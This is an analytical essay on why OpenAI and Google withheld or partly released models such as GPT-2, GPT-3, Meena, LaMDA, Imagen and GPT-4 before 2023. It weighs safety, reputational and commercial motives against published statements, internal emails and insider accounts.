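# Why large AI labs withheld models before 2023: safety concern, reputation and business interest

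## What was withheld before 2023, and the motives proposed

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Related models turn a written description into an image. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff) built working models of both kinds that they could have released, but withheld them from the public or released them only in part. This period ended soon after OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to everyone in late 2022, and people have disagreed since then about what the earlier caution meant. Some take it as a sign that AI companies will hold back a dangerous system even when doing so hurts them. Others think large firms were protecting their image and advertising income.

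A developer can open a model to different degrees. It can publish a paper describing the method, offer a demonstration that people can type into, or sell access through an interface while keeping the model on its own machines. It can also publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

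| Model | Developer | Date | What the developer kept back, and from whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Announced February 2019 | The full-size model, from all but selected partners | Nine months |
| Meena | Google | Announced January 2020 | The model and any demonstration, from outsiders | Three years, until its successor LaMDA powered Bard |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Announced June 2020 | The weights, from the public; the interface, from anyone without approval | Weights: no publication. Interface: 17 months |
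| LaMDA | Google | Announced May 2021 | The model, from all but small test groups | 22 months |
| Imagen | Google | Announced May 2022 | The code and any public demonstration, from outsiders | Google set no end date |
| Parti | Google | Announced June 2022 | The model, from the public | Google set no end date |
| Claude | Anthropic | Working version in 2022 | The model, from the general public | Until March 2023 |
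| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Trained by August 2022 | The model, until launch; its size and training method, after launch as well | About seven months for the model |

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 under a public plan it called staged release, which meant publishing a model in steps and watching for harm between them. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters (or weights, used here as a measure of size), but the company at first released only a version with 117 million. In May it published a version with 345 million and gave the two largest to partners in AI and security research. It released the full model nine months after the first announcement and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

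OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently, keeping the weights and offering the model through an interface, at first only to approved customers (OpenAI, 2020). By September 2020 it had received tens of thousands of applications for access. That month it gave Microsoft better terms, licensing GPT-3 for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021).

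Google kept its chatbot internal for longer. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) presented Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They declined to offer an outside demonstration but said that Google might share the weights "in the coming months". The team instead enlarged the model and renamed it LaMDA, which Google announced on 18 May 2021 (The Next Web, 2021). A few invited novelists tried a writing assistant built on it (O'Brien, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, 2023). In August 2022 Google began to admit small groups of Americans to an app called AI Test Kitchen (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022), where they could use LaMDA only through three set exercises (9to5Google, *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts*). General access came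 on 21 March 2023, when Google opened sign-ups in the United States and Britain for Bard, a chatbot that ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023).

In 2022 Google withheld its image models while OpenAI released a rival, DALL·E 2. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, reported that human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL·E 2, yet Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demonstration. A month later *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduced Parti, which Google also kept from the public. OpenAI meanwhile opened DALL·E 2 in steps, and its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users by September. Average picture quality therefore cannot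 explain Google's choice, but poor quality on particular subjects might, since Imagen did worse on pictures of people, which ordinary users would have asked for.

GPT-4 is the most doubtful entry in the table. The survey *ChatGPT* (2023) recorded that OpenAI opened it in March 2023, with text only, to ChatGPT subscribers and people on a waiting list. Its training is usually said to have ended in August 2022. The seven months of testing may count as withholding, or they may be the time that any product needs before sale. The same doubt applies to the other cases to some degree, because the definition depends on whether the developer "could have" released the model, and a developer that thinks its product is unfinished will say that it could not.

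The table is also biased, because it includes only models that their makers chose to talk about. A company whose reasons for withholding a model were awkward to state would be expected to stay silent, and its model would then be missing from the table.

### Six candidate motives

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) applied the word "catastrophic" to models with serious consequences for public safety or national security. Its list of domains to test included cyberattacks, autonomous operation, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The motive also includes what may be called race concern, the worry that releasing a model, even a harmless one, will push rivals to build and ship more powerful models faster and with less care.

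Ordinary harms are those a developer expects from a model in everyday use, such as bias, abuse, false statements, fraud and loss of privacy. Google's *LaMDA* announcement described dangers of this kind, in which a model absorbs biases, mirrors hateful speech or repeats misleading information. In 2019 OpenAI worried about uses such as phishing, impersonation and fake news, which are also ordinary harms, although disinformation on a national scale would be a borderline case.

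Reputational risk is the expected loss of public trust, customers or market value when a product misbehaves in public, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. Legal exposure is the expected cost of lawsuits and regulatory action, for example over defamation, copyright or injury. Both usually start with an ordinary harm, such as a false accusation that injures a real person, embarrasses the company and exposes it to a lawsuit. Because these are the company's own losses, they give it much less reason than concern for users does to prevent harm that nobody can trace to its source.

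Google is the main company suspected of withholding models to avoid cannibalization, which happens when a company's new product takes revenue from its existing one. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question in one paragraph gives people less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements.

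The last proposed motive is that the models were not ready to be products or were too expensive to run. A Google spokesman told Fox Business that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people can safely use every day. OpenAI described the models behind its 2020 interface as very expensive to run. This motive fits poorly with the fear of cannibalization. Dexter Thillien, an analyst whom O'Brien quoted in February 2023, thought ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive per query to seriously threaten Google's search business. If Google's managers judged their own chatbot the same way, they had less reason to fear that it would take business from search.

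### Two meanings of "safety"

Withholding a model "for safety" can mean guarding against catastrophic risk or against ordinary harms. The companies mostly used the word for ordinary harms. OpenAI credited "safety progress" when it removed the GPT-3 waiting list, and that progress consisted of models that followed instructions better, more truthful question answering, and a content filter. Former Google product manager Gaurav Nemade told Fox Business that the company's leaders refused a limited release of Meena because it fell short of Google's principles on safety and fairness. A company can hold a model to those standards without any view on whether AI might cause a disaster.

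The two concerns lead to different conduct. Ordinary harms tend to show up early and in small numbers, so a developer can open a model to a few people, correct what goes wrong and then widen access. Fixing a model's flaws does not reduce race concern, because a polite and accurate chatbot would alarm competitors more than a rude one. A company worried about ordinary harms should therefore release a model once it has dealt with the worst outputs, while a company with race concern should hold back even a finished product, at least until rivals have shipped something comparable.

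Much of the dispute depends on the difference between ordinary harms and catastrophic risk. A company's refusal to publish a biased image generator shows that it cared about bias, but this is only limited evidence that it would hold back a truly dangerous system. A firm with a working review process does have staff who can refuse a release, and they could also refuse a more dangerous one. However, restraint may cost far more when the model is the company's main source of income. Similarly, evidence that nobody at Google in 2020 feared a catastrophe would not show that the talk of safety was a pretext, because concern about ordinary harms may have been sincere.

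### How evidence can separate the motives

An observation favours one motive over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. In symbols, for an observation *E* and two rival motives *A* and *B*:

odds of *A* against *B* after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* given *A*) / P(*E* given *B*)

If the two probabilities are equal, the observation leaves the odds where they were, however vivid it may be.

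Suppose an imaginary company withheld a chatbot for exactly one of three motives. Observers learn that the company publicly said it feared bias and abuse, and that it later released the chatbot without fixing its known faults, within four months of a rival's successful launch. All the probabilities below are invented.

| Motive | Starting probability | Chance of such a statement | Chance of such a launch | Final probability |
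|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms | 33% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Reputational risk | 33% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 46% |
| Cannibalization | 33% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 46% |

The statement alone raises the probability that ordinary harms were the motive only from 33% to 36%, because a company with either of the other motives would probably have said the same thing. The launch counts more heavily, and against that motive. Once a rival has made faulty chatbots normal and begun to draw users away, holding back no longer protects reputation or revenue, but the harm to users remains. The launch doesn't help distinguish reputational risk from cannibalization, however, so it doesn't prove the advertising theory.

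The result also depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. A defender of the company could reply that holding back after the rival's launch would have spared users very little harm, so even a conscientious firm might have gone ahead. If the figure is raised to 0.5, the probability that the motive was concern about ordinary harms returns to 32%, almost where it began. In disagreements about real cases, both sides often accept what happened but differ over how likely it would have been under each motive. The calculation also assumes that, for a given motive, the statement does not make the launch more or less likely.

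What a lab published and what it withheld give some evidence of its motives. Saharia and colleagues published the sizes of Imagen's components, the number of training steps and the number of chips, while Google kept the model itself. A company worried about an AI race would be rather unlikely to do this, since competitors learn more from technical details than from a demonstration. A company worried about ordinary harms or its reputation would be quite likely to, because a technical paper can't itself be used to generate abusive material. The evidence is moderate, as industrial researchers publish out of habit and for their careers, and some would have done so even at a company that was worried about a race. OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4, selling access to the model but withholding the technical details. Concern about a race would predict this, but so would commercial secrecy, and the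 *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

### Overdetermination and divided companies

The imaginary company had exactly one motive, but real companies may have had several. A decision is overdetermined when each of several motives would have been enough on its own. Suppose Google's executives would have refused to release LaMDA over its false answers alone, and also over the likely embarrassment alone. They would then have withheld it even if one of those concerns had been absent. By that test neither motive made a difference, although together they account for the whole refusal.

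Each motive may also be too weak by itself, so that a company withholds a model only because of all of them together. Outsiders would see the same refusal either way. If concern about users was enough on its own, the company should keep withholding the model after the commercial reasons have gone, but if the refusal needed every motive, it should end as soon as any of them weakens. What a company does when one motive disappears is therefore better evidence of its reasons than what it did while all of them applied.

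OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing its weights: selling access would bring in income, others would find such large models difficult and expensive to run, and OpenAI could cut off misuse. The income is not evidence against the concern about misuse, because each would have given OpenAI a reason to sell access.

A company's motive is also hard to identify because many people take part in its decisions. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the researchers behind LaMDA, pressed Google to give outside researchers access, build the chatbot into its Assistant software and release a public demonstration. According to Fox Business, the Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives turned down the public demonstration. In a firm of that size, a launch often needs the agreement of several departments, any of which can stop it. A fairness reviewer may object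 to biased answers, a lawyer to defamation, a search manager to lost advertising and an engineer to the running cost. They need not share a reason or even know each other's. Google's spokesman said that reviews had barred the chatbot from wider release "for various reasons over the years", which would fit if the objections, and the people making them, changed between 2020 and 2022.

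## Reasons the companies published at the time

OpenAI explained its decisions at greater length than Google did, and its reasons changed from one model to the next. In the February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use large language models maliciously, to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. GPT-2 was still erratic, but a spammer could discard its bad output. OpenAI estimated that the model wrote reasonable passages about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

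OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

Catastrophic risk came into the announcement only indirectly. OpenAI quoted its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles in which it had predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It thought GPT-2 might be an early case. But the harms it listed were all ordinary. It also said that nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole. This could be read as concern about an AI race, but OpenAI gave it as a reason control would be difficult and did not propose a slowdown.

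OpenAI adopted staged release only in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's earlier stance. Before publishing the second version, OpenAI weighed how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would build something similar. It judged the new version riskier than the first but thought that many groups could already train a model like it. The availability of similar models favours release even when a model is harmful, because withholding it then achieves little.

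The evidence OpenAI gathered over the summer was mostly worrying. Its six-month follow-up reported research from Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team would. Automatic detectors had an accuracy in the low to mid-90s per cent, but OpenAI thought a usable one would probably need at least 99.9%. OpenAI wrote that these findings made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. In the same post, it released a 774-million-parameter version, more than twice the size of the previous one. By then, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, although none had published a full-size model.

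The full GPT-2 model followed on 5 November 2019, according to Synced (2019), a news site that covers AI research. One reason OpenAI gave was that readers found its text hardly more credible than that of the largest version already public, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Although other developers had released larger models since August, OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. For the last few months, it was therefore withholding GPT-2 partly to set a precedent, which is not among the six motives.

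Five years later, OpenAI gave a simpler account, saying it had the confidence to publish the weights because it had not observed significant misuse. The posts from 2019 show that replication by others, the small gain in credibility and the wish to set an example also influenced the decision.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended staged release after the argument over GPT-2, but it also described how the approach could fail. In 2022 the company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

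### The charge that GPT-2 was a publicity stunt

Many AI researchers were suspicious of the February announcement. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about research that was "too dangerous to release". It also supplied the main premise behind the accusation of hype, that GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model and impressive results from OpenAI were no surprise. On this view, the announcement drew coverage because OpenAI's refusal to publish was unusual.

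Some critics of the decision did not doubt OpenAI's motives. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release because that side had so far received little thoughtful input, but it did not claim to settle the question. Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the comparison with Photoshop, another tool for faking media that the world had survived, by arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

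OpenAI defended its decision by saying that it was testing a way to publish risky research. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where people had long argued over how to publish work that others could misuse. This does not refute the charge that it was seeking publicity, since a company can run a sincere experiment and also enjoy the attention. OpenAI did use the attention to recruit. It told readers it was hiring when it announced the decision in February and again when it announced the full release in November.

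OpenAI's actions after the headlines are better evidence. A company that only wanted publicity had little reason to spend nine months on partnerships with four research organizations, or to publish findings that made its own releases look riskier. OpenAI also did not invent the concern for GPT-2, since the prediction in the Charter came almost a year earlier. However, the follow-up took fairly few resources, and by then OpenAI had a public promise to keep. Publicity may well have influenced how OpenAI announced the decision, but it is a poor explanation of the decision as a whole.

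### GPT-3 and GPT-4: commercial reasons appear

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (June 2020) contrasted OpenAI's plan to sell a text generator with its earlier decision to withhold one for fear of misuse. OpenAI had expected this comparison and gave three reasons for keeping the weights of GPT-3: income, running costs and control of misuse. It argued that the third was consistent with its worry about GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that disinformation is difficult to prevent once a model is open, whereas an API let it approve customers and uses in advance.

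Before an application went live, OpenAI's reviewers asked how risky it was, who would use it, and how freely those users could generate text. They were most wary of products that let anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt. OpenAI preferred designs that kept a person in the loop or limited the length of the output, and said it would cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or radicalization. A developer that cared only about income would have had less reason to adopt such rules, though it might have adopted some to protect its reputation.

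OpenAI also acknowledged that its models were biased and that the bias would show in what they wrote, but it sold access anyway. Five months earlier, Google had given bias as one of its two reasons for not offering even a demonstration of Meena. The companies made opposite decisions about the same kind of harm, so the harm cannot fully explain either decision. The difference could be partly because OpenAI's customers were developers under review, while Google was considering a demonstration for outsiders in general. It could also be partly because OpenAI needed the money and Google did not.

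In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI raised something like catastrophic risk only as a reason for release. It expected that deploying powerful AI safely would be hard, and thought that selling GPT-3 would teach it how later deployments might go. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that misuse of its interface had often taken different forms from those it had feared most, and that research alone would not have taught it as much about safety. The first claim is a small admission that its 2019 fears were partly mistaken. The second is also convenient for OpenAI, whose income depends on deployment.

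OpenAI offered GPT-4 for sale in March 2023 but withheld most of the research behind it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no further details about the data or training method, and none about the model's size, hardware or training compute. It planned to share more with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report did not explain how knowing the number of parameters could help anyone do harm, or whether "safety" meant concern about a race between AI developers.

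OpenAI was more explicit in the system card, a long document on the model's risks attached to the report. It wrote that a race between developers could lower safety standards and speed up AI development, and gave this concern as one reason for spending months on testing before the launch. Forecasters it consulted on how to reduce the danger suggested, among other measures, delaying the launch by a further six months and making it quieter. OpenAI published this only after ChatGPT had started such a race, but it is the clearest published case of one of these developers linking the timing of a release to a race.

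Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition for secrecy about GPT-4, though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. His answer deserves more weight than the phrase in the report because it was less flattering to OpenAI.

### Google's papers and posts

Google's reasons were shorter and more uniform. In January 2020 Adiwardana and Luong wrote that safety and bias were a key focus and that, given the challenges, they were not releasing a demonstration of the chatbot Meena. MIT Technology Review reported that there would be no public version until Google had vetted the model. The longer technical paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), gives no reason for withholding it. The paper does show that the team saw a risk of offensive replies, because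 they removed potentially offensive messages from the training data and added a filter to catch sensitive or toxic replies from the finished chatbot.

The paper also contains evidence that Meena was unfinished, although Google did not give this as a reason. The team scored chatbots on how often their replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. The best version of Meena scored 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the strongest rival chatbots. In about a third of conversations with an earlier version, Meena ended up repeating itself, and in one it repeatedly told a person that it would love to go to Japan. A simple rule fixed most of this repetition. People could talk to the chatbots about anything in these tests. The team also had a separate set of fixed test conversations, which left out deeper factual questions that people might well have asked a chatbot from a search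 company.

Google never published a plain explanation of why outsiders could not use LaMDA in 2021. In its May announcement, Google described the risks and wrote that its highest priority was to minimize them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said at the company's developer conference that Google had focused on making LaMDA meet its "incredibly high standards on fairness, accuracy, safety and privacy", as Search Engine Land reported. Readers could infer that LaMDA did not yet meet those standards, but Pichai did not say so.

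The 2022 paper on LaMDA gives better grounds for that inference. Google's researchers found that known sources supported 73.2% of the model's replies about the outside world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in a test of teaching facts about the mountain, about 30% of its replies contained claims that couldn't be traced to a source. Training on examples labelled by people made the model safer, but it remained far below human performance on safety, and the team didn't yet have a solution for rare inappropriate replies. They wrote that this was "not the final version of LaMDA" and described their work as a recipe for eventually making versions fit for production, which is the closest Google came in its publications on these models to calling one unfinished.

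In 2022, Google's Imagen team wrote that it was withholding its image model because of possible misuse and because of what the model had learned from its data. One of the training sets contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The team's own checks suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes. Google's Parti team gave similar reasons for its image models, added the risk of disinformation, and declined to release its models, code or data without further safeguards.

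The last case, from January 2023, falls just after the period. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues presented MusicLM, a Google model that turns a written description into music, and wrote that they had no plans to release it. One of their concerns was the misappropriation of creative work. They tested how often the model copied its training music and found almost no exact copies, but approximate matches in about 1% of cases. A lawyer would have seen a possible copyright claim in that figure, but the researchers presented the copying as a question of responsibility to creators and did not mention lawsuits.

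### The reasons compared

| Model | Reason the developer gave | Which of the six motives this names | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Malicious use; later also the wish to set a precedent | Ordinary harms | Indirectly, through the Charter |
| GPT-3 (weights) | Income, running costs, control of misuse | Ordinary harms; cost of running the model | Not as a reason to withhold |
| GPT-4 (technical details and launch date) | Competition and safety; for the launch date, also fear of a race | Ordinary harms; catastrophic risk | Yes, in the system card |
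| Meena | Safety and bias | Ordinary harms | No |
| LaMDA | No plain statement; bias, hateful speech, false claims, a version that was not final | Ordinary harms; unfinished product | No |
| Imagen | Misuse, offensive training data, stereotypes | Ordinary harms | No |
| Parti | Bias, disinformation, lack of safeguards | Ordinary harms | No |
| MusicLM | Copying of training music | Ordinary harms, close to legal exposure | No |

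Neither company gave reputational risk or cannibalization as a reason for withholding any of the eight models. OpenAI did cite income from selling access and secrecy towards competitors, two commercial reasons outside the six motives. These are reasons to sell a model and keep its workings private, but not to keep people from using it.

A company chooses its published reasons with its audience in mind. Citing bias as a reason does it little harm, because researchers already know that models are biased and tend to approve of developers who admit it. If Google had written that a chatbot might reduce its advertising income, investors would have asked how much of that income was at risk. Google's silence about advertising is therefore to be expected whether or not advertising influenced its decision.

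A company's admission of a commercial motive is therefore much stronger evidence than its silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies with a commercial motive admit it in 20% of cases and companies without one claim it in 2%. If a company is equally likely to have the motive or not, an admission raises the probability that it does from 50% to 91%, while silence lowers it only to 45%. OpenAI's statements about income and competition are thus fairly strong evidence that these mattered to it, while the lack of any such statement from Google is almost no evidence either way.

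A second weakness is that the people who sign a paper may not have made the decision to withhold the model. Daniel Adiwardana, also known as Daniel De Freitas, helped write the post explaining why there would be no Meena demonstration, but he also pressed Google to show the chatbot to the public. The post gives the company's reason, which he may not have found sufficient.

The stated reasons still have some value as evidence where they are specific. Google's researchers measured LaMDA's unsupported claims and checked Imagen for stereotypes, so they did not invent these flaws as an excuse. But the flaws may not have been the deciding reason for withholding the models, since OpenAI sold access to a model despite its bias.

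### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

OpenAI's public reasons can be compared with several of its early private emails. The company published them in March 2024 in response to a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who left its board in 2018, had filed the month before. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that OpenAI did not have to share its science. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied to the email with "Yup".

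Sutskever's private email responded to an essay about a scenario in which AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, open publication would help anyone with few scruples and enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Some of OpenAI's founders therefore had a reason for secrecy based on catastrophic risk three years before GPT-2, although the company listed only ordinary harms when it withheld that model. In the same email, Sutskever also gave a self-interested reason for openness.

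The email is limited evidence of why OpenAI withheld any particular model, because it expresses only a general willingness to become secretive and Sutskever was writing about AI far more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI also selected the emails to defend itself against Musk's accusation that it had abandoned a promise of openness, so it had reason to choose those in which he had agreed to secrecy.

Musk's lawsuit adds little about the models of 2019 and 2020. He alleged in his complaint that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret mainly for commercial reasons, but an allegation is not evidence, and OpenAI had already cited competition as a reason. The early correspondence that both sides have published comes mostly from 2015 to 2018. It shows how the founders thought about secrecy, money and control before GPT-2 existed, but it cannot show why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 or sold access to GPT-3.

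## What insiders have said about Google's chatbots

Most of the inside evidence about Google's chatbots comes from people's recollections, whereas OpenAI's founders left emails from the time. Current and former Google employees have explained why the company kept Meena and LaMDA from the public, nearly always after ChatGPT had made that decision look like a mistake. The fullest history is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from March 2023, which Fox Business carried. Its reporters relied on a few named sources and many unnamed ones, and printed Google's replies. De Freitas and Shazeer, the researchers at the centre of the story, declined interviews.

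### The requests and the refusals

De Freitas began the chatbot around 2018 as a side project while he was an engineer at Google's YouTube. Around the same time, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to identify and track possible drone targets. Google dropped the project, promised to keep its AI out of weapons, and adopted seven AI principles, which included limiting unfair bias and testing for safety. Managers later cited these principles when they refused to release the chatbot.

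The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like OpenAI's release of GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who described the refusal, worked on the chatbot until 2020, so he could know what managers told the team. But the managers may not have given the team all their reasons, since citing fairness is as safe with colleagues as it is with the public.

The team asked only for a small release. A company worried only about ordinary harms had reason to agree, but one worried about its reputation had less reason, because a single leaked conversation could make headlines. Google may also have had no procedure for a partial release, and reviewers who can only approve or reject a product will tend to reject a flawed one.

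Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, then joined the project. From 2020 he and De Freitas also looked for ways to put the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. With that many users, even rare faults would occur often. If each user had one conversation a month and one conversation in 10,000 contained something offensive (an invented rate), Google would have 50,000 such conversations a month, while a start-up with 50,000 users would have five. This partly supports Google's claim that it had to be more careful than smaller companies, but it does not explain why executives also refused a small public demonstration.

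When Pichai presented LaMDA in May 2021, he played two recorded conversations in which the model spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. According to unnamed sources cited by Fox Business, researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after showing the model to Pichai at the last minute. Google was thus willing to advertise the chatbot while nobody outside the company could use it. Playing recordings ruled out unexpected answers during the presentation, which is consistent with fear of embarrassment but equally consistent with the prototype being unreliable.

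By then De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character Technologies. Their departure is stronger evidence than most of the later interviews because it came a year before ChatGPT, so hindsight could not have influenced their decision. It shows that they believed the refusals would continue and that Pichai would rather risk losing them than commit to a launch, though it does not show what he was afraid of.

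Shazeer has said little about why Google withheld the chatbot. In a video interview posted in January 2023, he recalled that it "caused a bit of a stir" inside Google and that he and De Freitas decided they would have "more luck launching stuff as a startup". His remark fits any of the motives that might slow a large company, and he was promoting a start-up at the time.

### Blake Lemoine and the release considered for 2022

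Google came closer to a release in 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine told the *Journal* that the company considered releasing a version at its conference that May but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside Google. In June he published conversations with the model. Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that Google had placed him on leave, and that he compared LaMDA to a child who happened to know physics. Google fired him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. The company said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data security rules.

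The dates are consistent with Lemoine's account, since an internal argument could well have come before the public one. But he is the only named source for it, he was in a dispute with his former employer, and in his account he was the cause of a major decision. Google also began letting small groups use LaMDA in August, the month after it fired him. If the controversy did stop a release, it either delayed that release by a few months or stopped only a wider one.

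If Lemoine's claim were true, it would mean that by the spring of 2022 Google's managers were prepared to release some version of LaMDA despite its false answers and whatever threat it posed to search. The prospect of a public argument about a sentient machine would then have been enough to stop them. That would make reputational risk a better explanation for withholding the model than ordinary harms or cannibalization, because Lemoine's beliefs did not make LaMDA more biased or more of a competitor to search.

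### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher in Google's AI ethics group, said the company had fired her because she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complained about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Fortune (2023) wrote that the company had "ousted some prominent researchers" who were examining the technology's risks.

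Critics can use the dispute to argue that Google cared more about how its models looked than about what they did. If Google had kept LaMDA private out of concern for users, it would have wanted research on how such models could hurt them, so its attempt to have the paper withdrawn makes more sense as an effort to limit criticism. The argument is weaker if Google's complaint about rigour was sincere, and a company can work on a problem and still resent an employee's description of it. Google's later conduct also fits either view. In May 2021 it promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and a week later Pichai presented LaMDA.

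Google probably refused a limited release of Meena before its dispute with Gebru, since Nemade left the project in 2020 and the dispute began late that year. If the dispute had an effect, it was on LaMDA. Once Google had publicly argued with a researcher about the dangers of language models, any chatbot that showed them would have seemed to prove her right. A bad launch would therefore have done more damage to Google's reputation, even if nobody at the company had changed their mind about the harms.

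Current and former employees similarly told the *Journal* that years of controversy, including the arguments over bias and Lemoine's dismissal, had left executives wary of what public demonstrations could do to Google's reputation and its search advertising business. Advertising could have suffered if a chatbot's absurd answers made users trust Google's search results less. People often quote the employees' account as evidence of cannibalization, in which a chatbot is good enough to replace search, but the account is consistent with either concern.

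### What Google's leaders said

Google gave its first explanations within days of ChatGPT's launch. On 5 December 2022, James Manyika, its senior vice president for technology and society, told a conference that the company had to be thoughtful about an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). His wording was similar to that of Google's papers and posts, and did not specify who would bear the risks.

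Executives were more specific with their own staff. At a company-wide meeting that month, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. CNBC reported the answers without disclosing its source, as TechRadar noted, and other outlets repeated them. According to Entrepreneur, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* also reported that executives feared releasing models too quickly would damage the brand.

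Dean connected the danger to false answers. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* quoted him saying that such models "can make stuff up", and he joked that one might say elephants lay the largest eggs. His concerns about Google's reputation and about accuracy were hard to separate, because people come to Google for correct answers and would blame it for wrong ones. He also thought that ChatGPT met a real need. Pichai told the same meeting that Google needed to be "bold and responsible", which does not favor any one motive.

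Dean's answer is some of the best evidence that reputational risk was a reason, because he cited the company's own interest when he could have spoken only of users. But his audience had just asked whether Google had fallen behind, and an executive facing that question will find it more comfortable to say that the company chose to be careful than that it failed to recognize what it had. Speakers at a meeting open to a large company's whole staff must also expect leaks. Dean was explaining Google's policy in December 2022, which may not have been the reason for withholding Meena almost three years earlier.

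Pichai gave a fuller account in October 2025, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quoted him saying that the chatbot still had many issues and that there was "a lot of risk" in releasing it. He said Google had not brought it to a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". That standard depends on whose product it is, so he seems to be saying more than that the chatbot was unfinished. The same chatbot might have been acceptable from a company that people expected less of.

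He added that he was excited when ChatGPT launched because he "knew the window had shifted". OpenAI's launch had changed what the public would tolerate without improving LaMDA, so his remark supports reputational risk as the reason for the delay more than concern about ordinary harms. He also said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway. Nobody can check this, and it makes the delay look small even though the team had been asking for a release since 2020.

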